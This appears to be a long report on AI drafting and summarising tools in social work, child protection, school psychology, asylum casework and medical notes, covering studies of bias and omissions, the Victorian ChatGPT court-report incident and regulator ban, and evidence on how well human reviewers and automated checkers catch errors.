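In a good note, the social worker records the questions she didn't ask. That can feel uncomfortable, but it stops the next reader from assuming that she asked them and got reassuring answers. She also separates her opinion from what people said, so that a court or a colleague can reject the opinion and still use the facts.

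A transcription tool could have drafted much of this. The quotations are in the audio, and the council can prompt the software to quote children word for word, name the speaker of each statement, mark long pauses and unclear speech, and keep hedges such as "not really". The worker has to supply the rest, which she could dictate in a minute in the car. A tool may also remind her of things she has forgotten. *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, by Joung, Nam and colleagues, reports on a two-week trial in South Korea with four social workers who visit older people at home. The AI scribe in the trial picked up information that the workers had missed in their interviews.

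The good note is more than three times as long as the poor one, and social workers already record too much. An hour's visit written up in this much detail would be unreadable. The worker needs it only for the few exchanges that a decision might rest on, and can cover ten minutes about a lost school jumper in one line.

### When the person's sex changes the summary

Anyone who was in the room can see the errors in the poor note. Parker points out that gender bias may be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain inaccuracy, because they see one note at a time and can't notice a slight, regular difference in how software describes men and women.

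The evidence for such a bias comes from the London School of Economics study mentioned earlier, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). Rickman used real descriptions of older people's needs that social workers in one London authority had written between 2010 and 2020. He had Meta's Llama 3, a language model, copy each text, changing only the person's sex, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He excluded texts that wouldn't make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched, which left 617 pairs.

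Four models then summarised both versions of each text at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 4 × 6). Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and BART and T5, from 2019, served as a baseline. Since the two versions of each text described identical needs, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the software.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. The older models showed some. In one case BART added a sentence about "unwise decisions" to the woman's summary and left it out of the man's. Gemma differed most:

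| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects how Gemma often opened a woman's summary with "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" but a man's with a direct statement about him. When summaries have a strict length limit, an opening like the woman's may also leave less room for facts. Gemma wrote that one man had gone into hospital after a fall and been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. For a woman with the same history, it mentioned "subsequent health complications". Another man's summary included a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck, while the matching woman's summary referred to her "current situation".

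Rickman also checked every summary for 54 medical terms to see whether the models had invented illnesses. In about 1.6 million checks, he found only 18 cases where a model had used a term that wasn't in the original. So the gap came mainly from what Gemma left out about women.

The overall gap was modest. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. Rickman didn't test whether a care manager who read these summaries would offer women less help, though he argues this could happen because managers judge urgency from the record before anyone makes a new assessment. The study also used short texts of at most 500 words and small models that newer ones have since replaced. It tested summaries of written notes, so we can't tell from it whether a tool that drafts from a recording has the same bias.

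Llama 3 may still show gender bias in other uses, despite its clean result here. Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when it summarised Wikipedia content. A council would have to test the model in the product it uses, on its own kind of notes. Rickman has published the code, so a council with a data analyst could repeat the experiment.

### Reading a long case file

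Case files grow with every visit, and AI can now read them for the worker. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested this with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was staying involved with some families for too long. The agency had 52,748 notes on 720 families whose cases it had closed, an average of 73 per family.

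Of these families, 654 had a service plan with specific activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The researchers wanted software to find the notes that recorded progress on those activities. They used Llama 3.1, a small model that runs on the agency's own computers, so no family's records left the building. They told the model to summarize each note and then, based on the summary, answer yes or no to whether the note showed progress on the activity. They did this for 100 cases, chosen so that equal numbers were short, medium, long and very long. One researcher read all 6,031 notes in those cases and consulted two colleagues from the agency about the difficult ones.

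The model agreed with the human reader on 80% of notes in the shortest cases and 73% in the two longest groups of cases. Raw agreement overstates performance on a yes-or-no test, since two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 in the shortest cases, 0.40 in long cases (about eight months to a year) and 0.47 in the longest.

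Most of the decline came from false alarms. The model missed 13% to 15% of the relevant notes whatever the length of the case. But of the notes that the human reader considered irrelevant, it marked 27% as relevant in the shortest cases and 47% in the long ones. A typical long case had about 60 notes. If 36 of them were relevant, the model would pick out about 42 notes, 11 of them wrongly, and miss 5 relevant ones. A worker who read only the notes it picked would skip less than a third of the notes, and she wouldn't know which relevant ones she had missed.

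Moon and colleagues traced the errors to several causes. Plans used phrases with a particular professional meaning, such as "safety plan", but the model counted any mention of safety. The researchers had removed names to protect families, so the model couldn't tell which parent had done something. It also missed a note that a mother was in hospital on a "Form 1", Ontario's paperwork for a compulsory psychiatric assessment, because it didn't connect the term with her mental health goal.

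A larger, newer model would recognise a Form 1, and an agency that runs the tool inside its own secure system could leave the names in. Better software would help less with the cases that puzzled the people. One plan said the agency would help two separated parents work with a mediator. The parents never did, and their caseworker reluctantly arranged visits between them herself. The agency's staff saw reasons for and against counting this as progress on the plan. Management might not count it, since mediating wasn't her job, but caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family.

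The plans also went out of date. In the longest cases, fewer of the later notes related to the agreed activities, because new problems had overtaken them. The researchers give the example of a parent placed under house arrest, who can no longer visit the child as the plan requires. The software could also help by showing when a month of notes has little to do with the plan, so that the worker can review it. Miscounting a few notes would do little harm for this purpose.

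## Drafting evaluations and reports for court

A reviewer can check most of a case note against a recording or the worker's memory of the visit. An evaluation also contains a conclusion, for example that a child is at unacceptable risk or that a pupil has a learning disability. A recording can't confirm this conclusion, because the professional has to reach it by weighing evidence that may conflict. To check it, a reader has to ask whether the evidence supports it, what evidence counts against it, and whether the signer considered the evidence on both sides.

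A language model can write a conclusion without weighing the evidence. If a social worker asks for three paragraphs explaining why a child should stay at home, the model will probably write them, and it could use the same facts to argue for removal. If she asks an open question instead, current models can work through the evidence step by step and may notice a contradiction that a tired person has missed. But a worker who accepts the result may not have weighed the evidence herself.

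### The doll in the Victorian court report

The most detailed official account of such a failure is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024 by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria.

The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, none of them against the child. Within days of learning of the concerns, the state's child protection service applied to the Children's Court, which removed the child from the parents' care under interim orders. In about September 2023, a child protection worker wrote a protection application report for the court. Judges use these reports to decide whether a child needs protection and what order to make. The reports cover the family's strengths as well as the risks, with the worker's own assessment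 of both.

The report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the parents' strengths, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided to support the child's development. It also referred to "alleged misconduct" and described the adults as caring and supportive. The Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, which runs the service, told OVIC that this wording downplayed the risk of sexual and psychological harm to the child.

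Only someone with access to the worker's ChatGPT account could see the prompts, so it is uncertain how the sentence arose. The worker told the department that they used ChatGPT to save time and to look more professional, for instance by turning dot points into paragraphs. A model asked to write up a family's strengths from a list that includes toys could easily produce such a sentence, because toys are usually a good sign.

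The worker claimed to have checked and edited ChatGPT's output. The team manager reviewed and signed off the report, and the department filed it. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a department lawyer read it and thought the language was odd and the risk assessment inadequate. The lawyer suspected that ChatGPT had been used and reported the concern. The department withdrew the report, filed a replacement, told the family and reported the incident to OVIC in December 2023. The error did not change any decision about the child.

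A reader could find the contradiction from the document alone, without a recording or case file, but two people missed it. The prose helped the lawyer notice the problem, because it mixed American spellings and ornate sentences with some that made no sense. Those clues are disappearing, since a current model can write plain Australian English on request. A model given the whole file would probably also detect the contradiction about the doll. But if a worker pasted in only the notes on family strengths, the model would make the same mistake in better prose.

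The worker denied entering names or other identifying details. Colleagues described a demonstration in which the worker had typed in clients' names, and OVIC concluded that the worker had probably done the same for the report. It reasoned that someone trying to save time was unlikely to remove every identifying detail and then put them all back. The child's parents and carer reported feeling anxious or overwhelmed when they learned of the disclosure.

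### A hundred more cases

The department then had senior staff review all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. They found signs of ChatGPT in the court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments of 100 cases, about 13%. One document praised a mother's "genuine care and unwavering dedication". Another described a home with empty pizza boxes, mildewed bathrooms and "overflowing trash cans", an American phrase.

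The figure of 100 isn't a count of AI-written documents, because the reviewers were also looking for poor practice in the unit and often couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or a person had written a bad passage. They sometimes disagreed with each other, and they would have missed AI text that read normally. Readers also can't tell from the style whether the description of the messy home is true. Only someone who had been in the house could say whether the mention of pizza boxes is a vivid and useful observation or an invention that could help to remove a child.

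The reviewers thought that none of the other documents had affected the assessment of risk as badly as the doll passage. OVIC read nine of them and agreed. In October 2024, Georgie Crozier, an opposition member, asked the minister for children, Lizzie Blandthorn, whether the department had identified every document that staff might have drafted with AI. According to the transcript in the Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024), Blandthorn replied that the department was taking OVIC's recommendations seriously and implementing them, but she didn't say that it had identified every document.

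Use of the chatbot went well beyond one team. Between July and December 2023, nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website on a work device. The logs recorded the visits but not what anyone typed. The chief information officer emailed everyone who had visited the site to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

### The finding and the two-year ban

OVIC found that the department, not the worker, had seriously breached its duties under Victorian privacy law to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to keep it secure. The department pointed to its technology policy, its online privacy and security training, its code of conduct, and three briefings for managers that had mentioned AI. OVIC held that ordinary child protection workers could not learn from any of this whether or how to use ChatGPT. The department did not publish guidance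 warning staff against using AI for child protection queries until 25 October 2023, after the worker had used ChatGPT for the report.

The department accepted that the breaches had occurred. Its secretary, Peta McCannon, called the report an isolated incident and argued that OVIC had not found that any staff had used AI to generate content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had found that staff had done so.

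OVIC decided that guidance alone couldn't manage the risk in child protection and issued a compliance notice, which it is an offence to disobey. The department had to:

- direct child protection staff not to use web-based AI text tools in their work;
- block 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026;
- look regularly for similar products and block those too;
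- keep Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, away from the same staff for the same two years;
- report to OVIC every six months on how well the measures were working.

OVIC acknowledged that some uses might carry less risk and that models might get better at handling context. The department could therefore apply to lift parts of the ban early if it produced verifiable evidence that its other safeguards were good enough.

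The blocking requirements have expired. Neither OVIC nor the department appears to have announced an extension, a new notice or a decision to let child protection staff use AI. In August 2026, OVIC's web page for its report showed no updates since September 2024.

Repeating what the worker did remains unacceptable after the notice ends, because the notice set no end date for the direction to staff and the privacy principles still apply. The regulator also revised its general advice in June 2026. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) tells all public bodies to keep personal information out of public chatbots, and not to use such chatbots to "formulate decisions, undertake assessments" or do other work with consequences for individuals. In one of its invented scenarios, which resembles the doll case, an employee has a chatbot evaluate whether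 a prisoner should get parole, does no evaluation of their own, and recommends refusal. The supervisor spots the bad reasoning and rewrites the report, which the real manager in 2023 did not do. DFFH's *Funded organisations and data security* similarly tells organisations the department funds not to enter client information or case notes into public AI applications.

It is still unclear whether child protection staff may now use AI that their employer controls, such as Copilot. OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) generally permits workplace tools but advises care wherever the output could significantly affect someone, including in early steps of a decision such as summarising the evidence. In its example, a woman complains to a regulator about a government department and asks for $20,000. A complaints officer uses AI to cut her 20 pages to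 two and sends the department only the summary. The department agrees that the events happened, but calls them trivial and offers $1,000. The summary had made her harm look minor, although neither a person nor the AI had formally decided that it was.

### Psychological and school evaluations

A school psychologist's evaluation usually combines test scores, interviews with parents and teachers, a classroom observation and earlier records. Automation is appealing because American schools must generally complete a child's first evaluation within 60 days of the parent's consent, and they average more than 1,000 pupils per school psychologist, about twice the number that the National Association of School Psychologists recommends.

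An assessor can give an approved AI tool the score tables and ask for a paragraph on each test, or have it draft the child's history from an interview transcript. She might then ask it to combine everything into a summary, an opinion on eligibility and a list of recommendations. Describing the scores is mostly transcription, but the summary requires judgement. It has to explain why a child does well on one test and badly on another, or why the parents and the teacher describe the child differently, and the tool can write a fluent explanation even if the assessor doesn't have one.

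In the 1960s, psychologists at the Mayo Clinic were already using a computer to print statements about patients' personality tests, and test publishers still sell automated interpretive reports. These programs mostly match a score to a sentence that an expert wrote in advance, so the same score yields the same sentence, and a psychologist can find out which rule produced it. A language model composes new sentences each time and can combine the scores with anything else in the prompt. Its reports read better as a result, but it is harder to trace why a particular claim is there.

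Psychologists are adopting AI quickly, but surveys provide little information about its use in evaluations. In the American Psychological Association's 2025 survey of practising psychologists, 56% had used AI in their work in the past year, up from 29% in 2024. The most common use was help with emails and other routine writing. Fewer studies have directly tested AI-written evaluations than AI-written IEP goals. The closest evidence comes from the psychiatrists' notes that a model rewrote, nearly all of which contained speculation afterwards. A model that speculates when only rewriting a clinician's notes will probably speculate at least as much when asked to interpret.

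Asking readers whether a report seems accurate won't show whether it is. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave each of his students what he said was an individual personality sketch. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average, but all had received the same text, much of it from an astrology book. Parents may likewise recognise their child in a paragraph about needing structure and encouragement, even though it would fit most children.

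The American Psychological Association's ethics code already covers most of the issues with using AI in these reports. Psychologists must base the opinions in their reports and testimony on information and techniques sufficient to support them. They must choose automated scoring and interpretation services based on evidence that they are valid, and they remain responsible for interpreting the results. A general-purpose chatbot rarely comes with evidence that its interpretation of a given test is valid. In 2025 the association also advised psychologists to check AI output for accuracy, watch for bias, tell patients when they use AI tools and not let the software replace their own judgement. The school psychologists' association expects its members to use professional judgement in evaluating computer-assisted findings. These rules don't forbid AI drafting, but they rule out signing an interpretation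 that the psychologist couldn't have reached and defended without the AI.

### Correct scores, unsupported conclusion

Leah is an invented nine-year-old whose teacher says she loses track of instructions. A psychologist gives her three tests. On each, the average for her age is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15.

| Test | Score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
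| Verbal comprehension | 97 | 42nd |
| Working memory (holding information in mind while using it) | 85 | 16th |
| Word reading | 92 | 30th |

The psychologist pastes in the table with the teacher's comment, and the AI tool drafts this:

> Leah scored 97 on verbal comprehension (42nd percentile), 85 on working memory (16th percentile) and 92 on word reading (30th percentile). Her significant weakness in working memory explains why she loses track of instructions in class and is consistent with a specific learning disability in reading.

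A reviewer who compares the draft with the score sheet will find every number correct, but the draft's second sentence makes three claims that the scores don't support.

The first is that the weakness is significant. No test measures perfectly, and a child who took the same one on another day would probably get a slightly different score. Suppose the two tests each have a reliability of 0.91, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The typical error in one score is then:

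15 × √(1 − 0.91) = 4.5 points

The typical error in the gap between two scores is larger, because both can be off:

√(4.5² + 4.5²) ≈ 6.4 points

By the usual 95% standard, a psychologist can treat a gap as more than measurement error only if it exceeds about 1.96 × 6.4 ≈ 12.5 points, and Leah's is 12. Even a gap that passed this test might be common. If the two abilities correlate at 0.5 among children, about one child in five scores at least 12 points lower on working memory than on verbal comprehension.

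The second claim is that working memory "explains" what happens in class. Leah might have hearing loss, be anxious, or sit beside a noisy corridor. The psychologist tested her in a quiet room and has no evidence yet on any of these.

The third claim concerns disability. Leah's reading score is a little below average, and one score can't establish eligibility. Federal rules require a group that includes the parents to use several sources of information, have someone observe the child's performance, and rule out causes such as a hearing problem or limited English. A score of 92 is also consistent with having no disability, so the phrase "consistent with" is less cautious than it sounds, and a later reader may remember only the diagnosis.

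A version that the psychologist could defend is less satisfying to read:

> Leah's working memory score was 12 points below her verbal comprehension score. A gap of this size can come from measurement error and is common among children her age. I have not yet observed her in class, and the school has no recent hearing test on file. These scores do not show why she loses track of instructions or whether she has a disability.

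This text sets out the school's next step, which the first draft would have discouraged anyone from taking. AI could still have helped. Given the reliability figures from the test manuals, a current model can do this arithmetic, and if the psychologist asks what else could explain the teacher's comment, it will probably suggest a hearing test. But if the psychologist asks it to write the interpretation section, it may supply an interpretation the evidence doesn't support, because such sections usually contain one.

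### Expert reports written with AI

Psychologists and social workers sometimes serve as expert witnesses. Two American rulings, neither about child welfare, show the kinds of problems AI can cause them.

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal case about Minnesota's deepfake law, the state relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting the declaration, which cited academic articles that didn't exist. He explained the mistake and offered a corrected version, but Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to accept a replacement. She objected because he had sworn to the text without checking it, which damaged his credibility on everything else in it. She did not object to experts using AI.

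In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, a damages expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculations but couldn't recall what he had typed. The judge asked Copilot a similar question on three court computers and got three answers, roughly $948,000, $949,000 and $951,000. The differences were small, but an expert can't explain a result he can't reproduce. The judge ruled that lawyers in his court must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can first hold a hearing on its reliability. An assessor who asks a chatbot whether a father poses a risk would face the same questions about what she typed and whether she would get the same answer again, but about a much less precise judgement.

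Australian courts have more detailed rules, which differ from court to court. The Supreme Court of New South Wales forbids experts to use generative AI to draft report content unless the court gives permission. UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) links to AI practice notes or directions from at least seven courts and tribunals in the state. Victoria is more permissive. The 2024 guidelines from its Supreme Court did not cover witnesses or experts, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users*, but a newer practice note has a wider scope and separates public AI tools from closed ones. Under the note, people remain responsible for what they file whether or not they used AI, and inaccuracies can lead to an order to pay the other side's costs, as Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria* reports. The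 state's County Court requires specific caution when AI helps to prepare affidavits, witness statements and similar evidence, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI*.

The rules closest to parenting evaluations are those of the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia. Its chief justice, William Alstergren, has issued a practice direction on AI, and lawyers should give a copy to any private expert they engage, according to Australasian Lawyer's *FCFCOA practice direction on AI use lists obligations for all court users*. In the direction, the court acknowledges that AI is now part of ordinary drafting, search and transcription software. A total ban would therefore be hard to follow, since an assessor may not know which features of her word processor use AI. A rule that she must form her opinion before asking AI for a draft is easier to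 apply, because she knows whether she has done so.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office has piloted a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts for caseworkers, whose decisions depend even more on judgement. In the interview, a person tells an official what happened to them and what they fear, often through an interpreter. A caseworker then reads the transcript and decides, among other things, whether to believe the account.

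The department's evaluation, published in April 2025, found that the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case. It also found that 9% of them were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the pilot. Fewer than half of the people who tested the tool said it gave them the correct information.

The 9% figure combines missing references, which make a summary slower to check, with false statements, which could lead to the wrong decision. Because the faulty summaries were removed, the pilot provides little evidence of what caseworkers would do with them. In daily use nobody would remove them first, and at that rate a caseworker who handled 100 claims would receive about nine.

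Asylum decisions are unusually sensitive to small changes of wording, because officials look for inconsistencies between a person's accounts. Suppose a man says in his interview, "They came in March, or maybe after the rains, I'm not sure." The summary of the interview records that men came to his house in March. His written statement gives the date as May, so the caseworker sees a contradiction and doubts the rest of his story. The summary has made his honest uncertainty look like lying, much as one case note did in *Re A*.

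When the evaluation came out, ministers announced they would extend the use of AI to speed up asylum decisions. The same method has since been used in child safeguarding. The Disclosure and Barring Service described its system for AI summaries in a transparency record published in October 2026. Illingworth reports that the summaries involve three models. It is a crime for someone the service has barred to seek work with the people the ban covers, so a mistaken impression at the start of a case can end a career.

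A caseworker can protect her own judgement by reading the transcript first and then checking the summary for anything she missed, though this gives up most of the 23 minutes the summary would save.

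## Reading a draft before signing: what people catch and miss

Organisations that adopt AI drafting usually reassure people that a professional reads and corrects every draft before signing it. If this review works, it fixes most of the errors described so far. Researchers have tested it mainly with doctors, who left roughly half to two-thirds of the errors in place in two experiments.

### How much signers change

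Taylor gives the most detailed figures on editing, from the same University of California, Davis, pilot in which physicians rated their drafts for errors. The vendor counted the words that physicians added, replaced or deleted in 960 notes. Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average, and another changed 69.3%.

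These figures can't show whether the physicians caught the errors, because Taylor measured editing separately from errors and did not match the two note by note. At the median, a doctor editing a 400-word note changes about 36 words. All of those changes could be stylistic and leave a wrong dose in place, while changing one word could fix a serious error. One Davis draft recorded an anxiety medication as the patient's when it was the spouse's. Many untouched notes may have needed no change, since the physicians had no concerns about two-thirds of the drafts they rated, but a note that nobody read would look the same in the data.

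Editing rates are more useful as a warning. Taylor suggests tracking how many notes staff edit heavily and how many they leave unchanged. If a team's share of unchanged notes rises from 15% to 40%, either the drafts have improved or people have stopped reading them, and a manager can check a few to find out which.

Doctors' own accounts of their editing vary as much as the Davis data. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey, about 41% of the 141 British GPs who used these tools said they corrected nearly all the documents, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, though they could judge only the ones they had noticed. More than a third said errors were more common when several patients or carers were in the room, as is normal on a home visit to a family.

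### How long they spend

Social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said they spent between two minutes and an hour checking drafts. Parker, who works there, describes a range from a few minutes to "hours" and says it is unclear how well human review works. The institute also found that social workers accept full responsibility for what the AI tools write but disagree about how accurate the tools are and what a human check should involve.

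The errors a worker can catch depend on how long they spend reviewing the draft. At about 240 words a minute, a worker can read a 500-word note once in two minutes, without comparing it to anything. That is enough to catch a wrong name or a garbled sentence. In an hour, a worker can replay an hour-long visit once and catch a denial that the note attributes to the mother but that she never made.

The longer check uses up much of the time that the tool saved, as Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health in Connecticut, complains in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. She adds that employers who expect greater efficiency may leave clinicians less protected time for review. Poor drafts take up even more of the time saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between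 patients and their doctors at a rural health system, where AI drafted the doctors' replies. A council that counts the minutes saved on writing should therefore subtract the minutes staff spend on checking. If staff spend hardly any time on checking, they may not be reading the drafts carefully.

### Experiments with faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues published the best-known test, a 2025 simulation, in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained an error. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

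Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that, for each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the error, and 7 to 9 (35% to 45%) sent the draft unedited. So four to eight physicians per draft changed the text but left the error in, which is direct evidence that editing a draft doesn't ensure its errors are caught.

The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of each type of error, inaccurate facts and potentially harmful omissions, according to published figures on human reviewers collected in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

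A simulation may understate how careful people are, because nobody will come to harm and the patients aren't the physician's own. It could also overstate their care, because more than one draft in five was faulty in the simulation, whereas the Davis physicians found a potentially serious error in about one in 20. People who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons miss a larger share when weapons are rare, and a signer who has read 30 sound drafts in a row may likewise stop expecting a bad one.

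In *CARE*, a paper on software for checking medical summaries, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment using errors that the AI had made by itself. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, with the source text beside the AI's summary. They marked important source sentences that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. For about half the reviews, the software highlighted likely errors.

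In the 38 reviews without highlighting, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences. Reviews took 11.4 minutes on average. One clinician found 70% of the omissions and another found 20%, so the chance that an error survived depended heavily on who checked the draft.

The three clinicians were also co-authors of the paper, which used an AI model to determine what counted as an omission. By that standard, only about 15% of the sentences the clinicians marked were omissions, so they may have marked too much, or the standard may have been too narrow. They still missed about half of the omissions, even though they had the source open, had been told to look for gaps, and were giving the draft far more attention than it would get in most offices.

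Suppose a council drafts 10,000 notes a year and 5% contain a serious error, close to the Davis figure. If signers caught half, 250 notes would go into the files with the error. If they caught a third, as Biro's physicians did, about 330 would. Neither experiment involved social workers or teachers, and signers who were at the visit may catch more. The direct evidence from social work is two anecdotes, one about a worker who caught the invented suicidal thoughts and one about a colleague who missed the passage about a cat.

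### Why careful people miss errors

The main explanation for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, both known from research on aviation and task monitoring long before language models. People act on an automated system's wrong advice, and they overlook problems it didn't flag. This happens partly because they rely on mental shortcuts and partly because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people expect to be held accountable for the result.

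Experiments on AI advice show the bias clearly, though judging a recommendation is a different task from proofreading a note. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert changed their answer on whether the proportion was above 25% to match the AI's. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these, but in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, the expert's first answer had been right. The share of correct answers abandoned must be higher among the assessments where the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

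The pathologists had at least formed their own view before they saw the AI's. A social worker who opens a finished draft often hasn't.

Fluent text also makes mistakes harder to notice. In handwritten notes, a gap or a crossed-out word shows where the writer was unsure. A language model records clear remarks and guesses in the same tone. Andrews told TechTarget that one of her patients had said she supposed she could eat more meat for protein, and the AI tool recorded the patient as a vegetarian. The inference is plausible, and a reader who didn't remember the remark would have no reason to question it.

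Memory fades quickly too. In the Davis pilot, a quarter of the ratings came more than 21 hours after the visit. A social worker with four visits in a day may not open the first draft until the next morning. By then she may remember what worried her but not whether the mother said "sometimes" or "never". Reading the draft can also change what she remembers. In experiments since the 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and others have shown that some people who read a misleading account of an event later remember that version. If a signer checks a draft only against her memory, the two may agree because she has just read the draft.

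Omissions are even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, points out that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research the tool was supposed to do. Biro's physicians, however, caught omissions about as often as false statements, possibly because doctors know from training what a safe reply to a symptom should contain. Social workers have similar expectations about some things, such as whether anyone saw the child alone. But no professional standard would lead a reader to expect a note to mention a boy hiding under his bed with the dog.

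### Software that checks the draft

If people read drafts badly, a second AI model could check them too. Some products already include such a checker, which doesn't tire. It performs well on one half of the task, deciding whether the record supports the statements in a draft. In their audit of three commercial tools, Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of AI checkers that had access to the patient's record. The best version agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries.

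The 93.2% agreement rate doesn't by itself show that the checker catches errors. Most statements in a decent draft have support, so a checker that approved everything would also score well. If 90% of the statements were sound, it would agree with the clinicians 90% of the time without catching any errors. At 93.2% agreement, the checker and a clinician would disagree on about two statements in a 30-statement note.

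Checkers do much worse at omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one fact removed, added or altered in one of the notes. They had a model score the notes against the transcript, using eight different sets of instructions. When a fact was added or altered, the faulty note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

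In practice, a checker sees only one note, with no error-free version to compare it with. One version of the checker, asked whether the note was faithful and complete, flagged about 40% of the notes that were missing a fact, but also 32% of the complete ones. A busy team would soon ignore warnings like that. Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look for.

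Changing the task helped more than rewording the instructions. When the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, it caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Doing both steps in a single request caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both methods missed most omissions, and they failed when another part of the note mentioned the missing fact. To limit costs, the researchers ran the main tests without letting the models reason first. A model from a different developer did better with the same instructions, so stronger models will probably catch more omissions.

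Software for finding omissions in AI drafts is improving. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that lists the ten likeliest omissions in each AI-written hospital summary. Two physicians reviewed the 250 suggestions it made for 25 summaries. At least one physician judged 141 of them (56.4%) to be meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71 (28.4%). The corresponding counts for a rival method based on a general-purpose model were 83 and 17. The physicians disagreed about half of the 141, so part of the difficulty is that professionals don't agree on what a summary must contain. The test also doesn't show how many omissions the program failed to list.

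Buyers should ask what a checker looks for. Fox and colleagues, who sell evaluation software, published the instructions for a checker their company uses. Under these instructions, the model did not count information missing from the note as an error. A vendor could truthfully say that such a tool checks every note, even though it ignores omissions, the most common kind of error in published audits.

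A checker works only from the material it receives, so if the software transcribed "can't" as "can", the checker will confirm the false sentence.

Warnings help only if the signer acts on them. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians detected 60.3% of omissions when the software highlighted likely errors and 50.4% when it didn't, a difference that chance could explain. The figure with highlighting was 79.0% if everything the software highlighted is counted, whether or not the clinician marked it. But when an AI model assessed 70 of the edited summaries, it found no fewer omissions in those written with highlighting than in those written without it. The reviews with highlighting also took no longer, which suggests that the clinicians saw many of the warnings but didn't act on them. The study gave no sign that highlighting made clinicians less attentive, though this could happen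 if signers stop reading carefully when the checker finds no errors.

### The unaided note

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that a tired professional's own note may be no better, and that nobody reviews it. Fox and colleagues found some support for this while building their test. They had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. The British notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the American ones 7.1. More than half of the discrepancies in the British notes were missing facts. In others, the note stated a guess as a certainty, as when "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

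No human confirmed those counts, and a good short note leaves out a lot on purpose, so the true number of errors is probably lower. Although reviewers miss half the errors in AI drafts, the signed notes may be no worse than the ones people used to write. If a draft has six errors and the signer removes three, the signed note has fewer errors than an unaided note with five.

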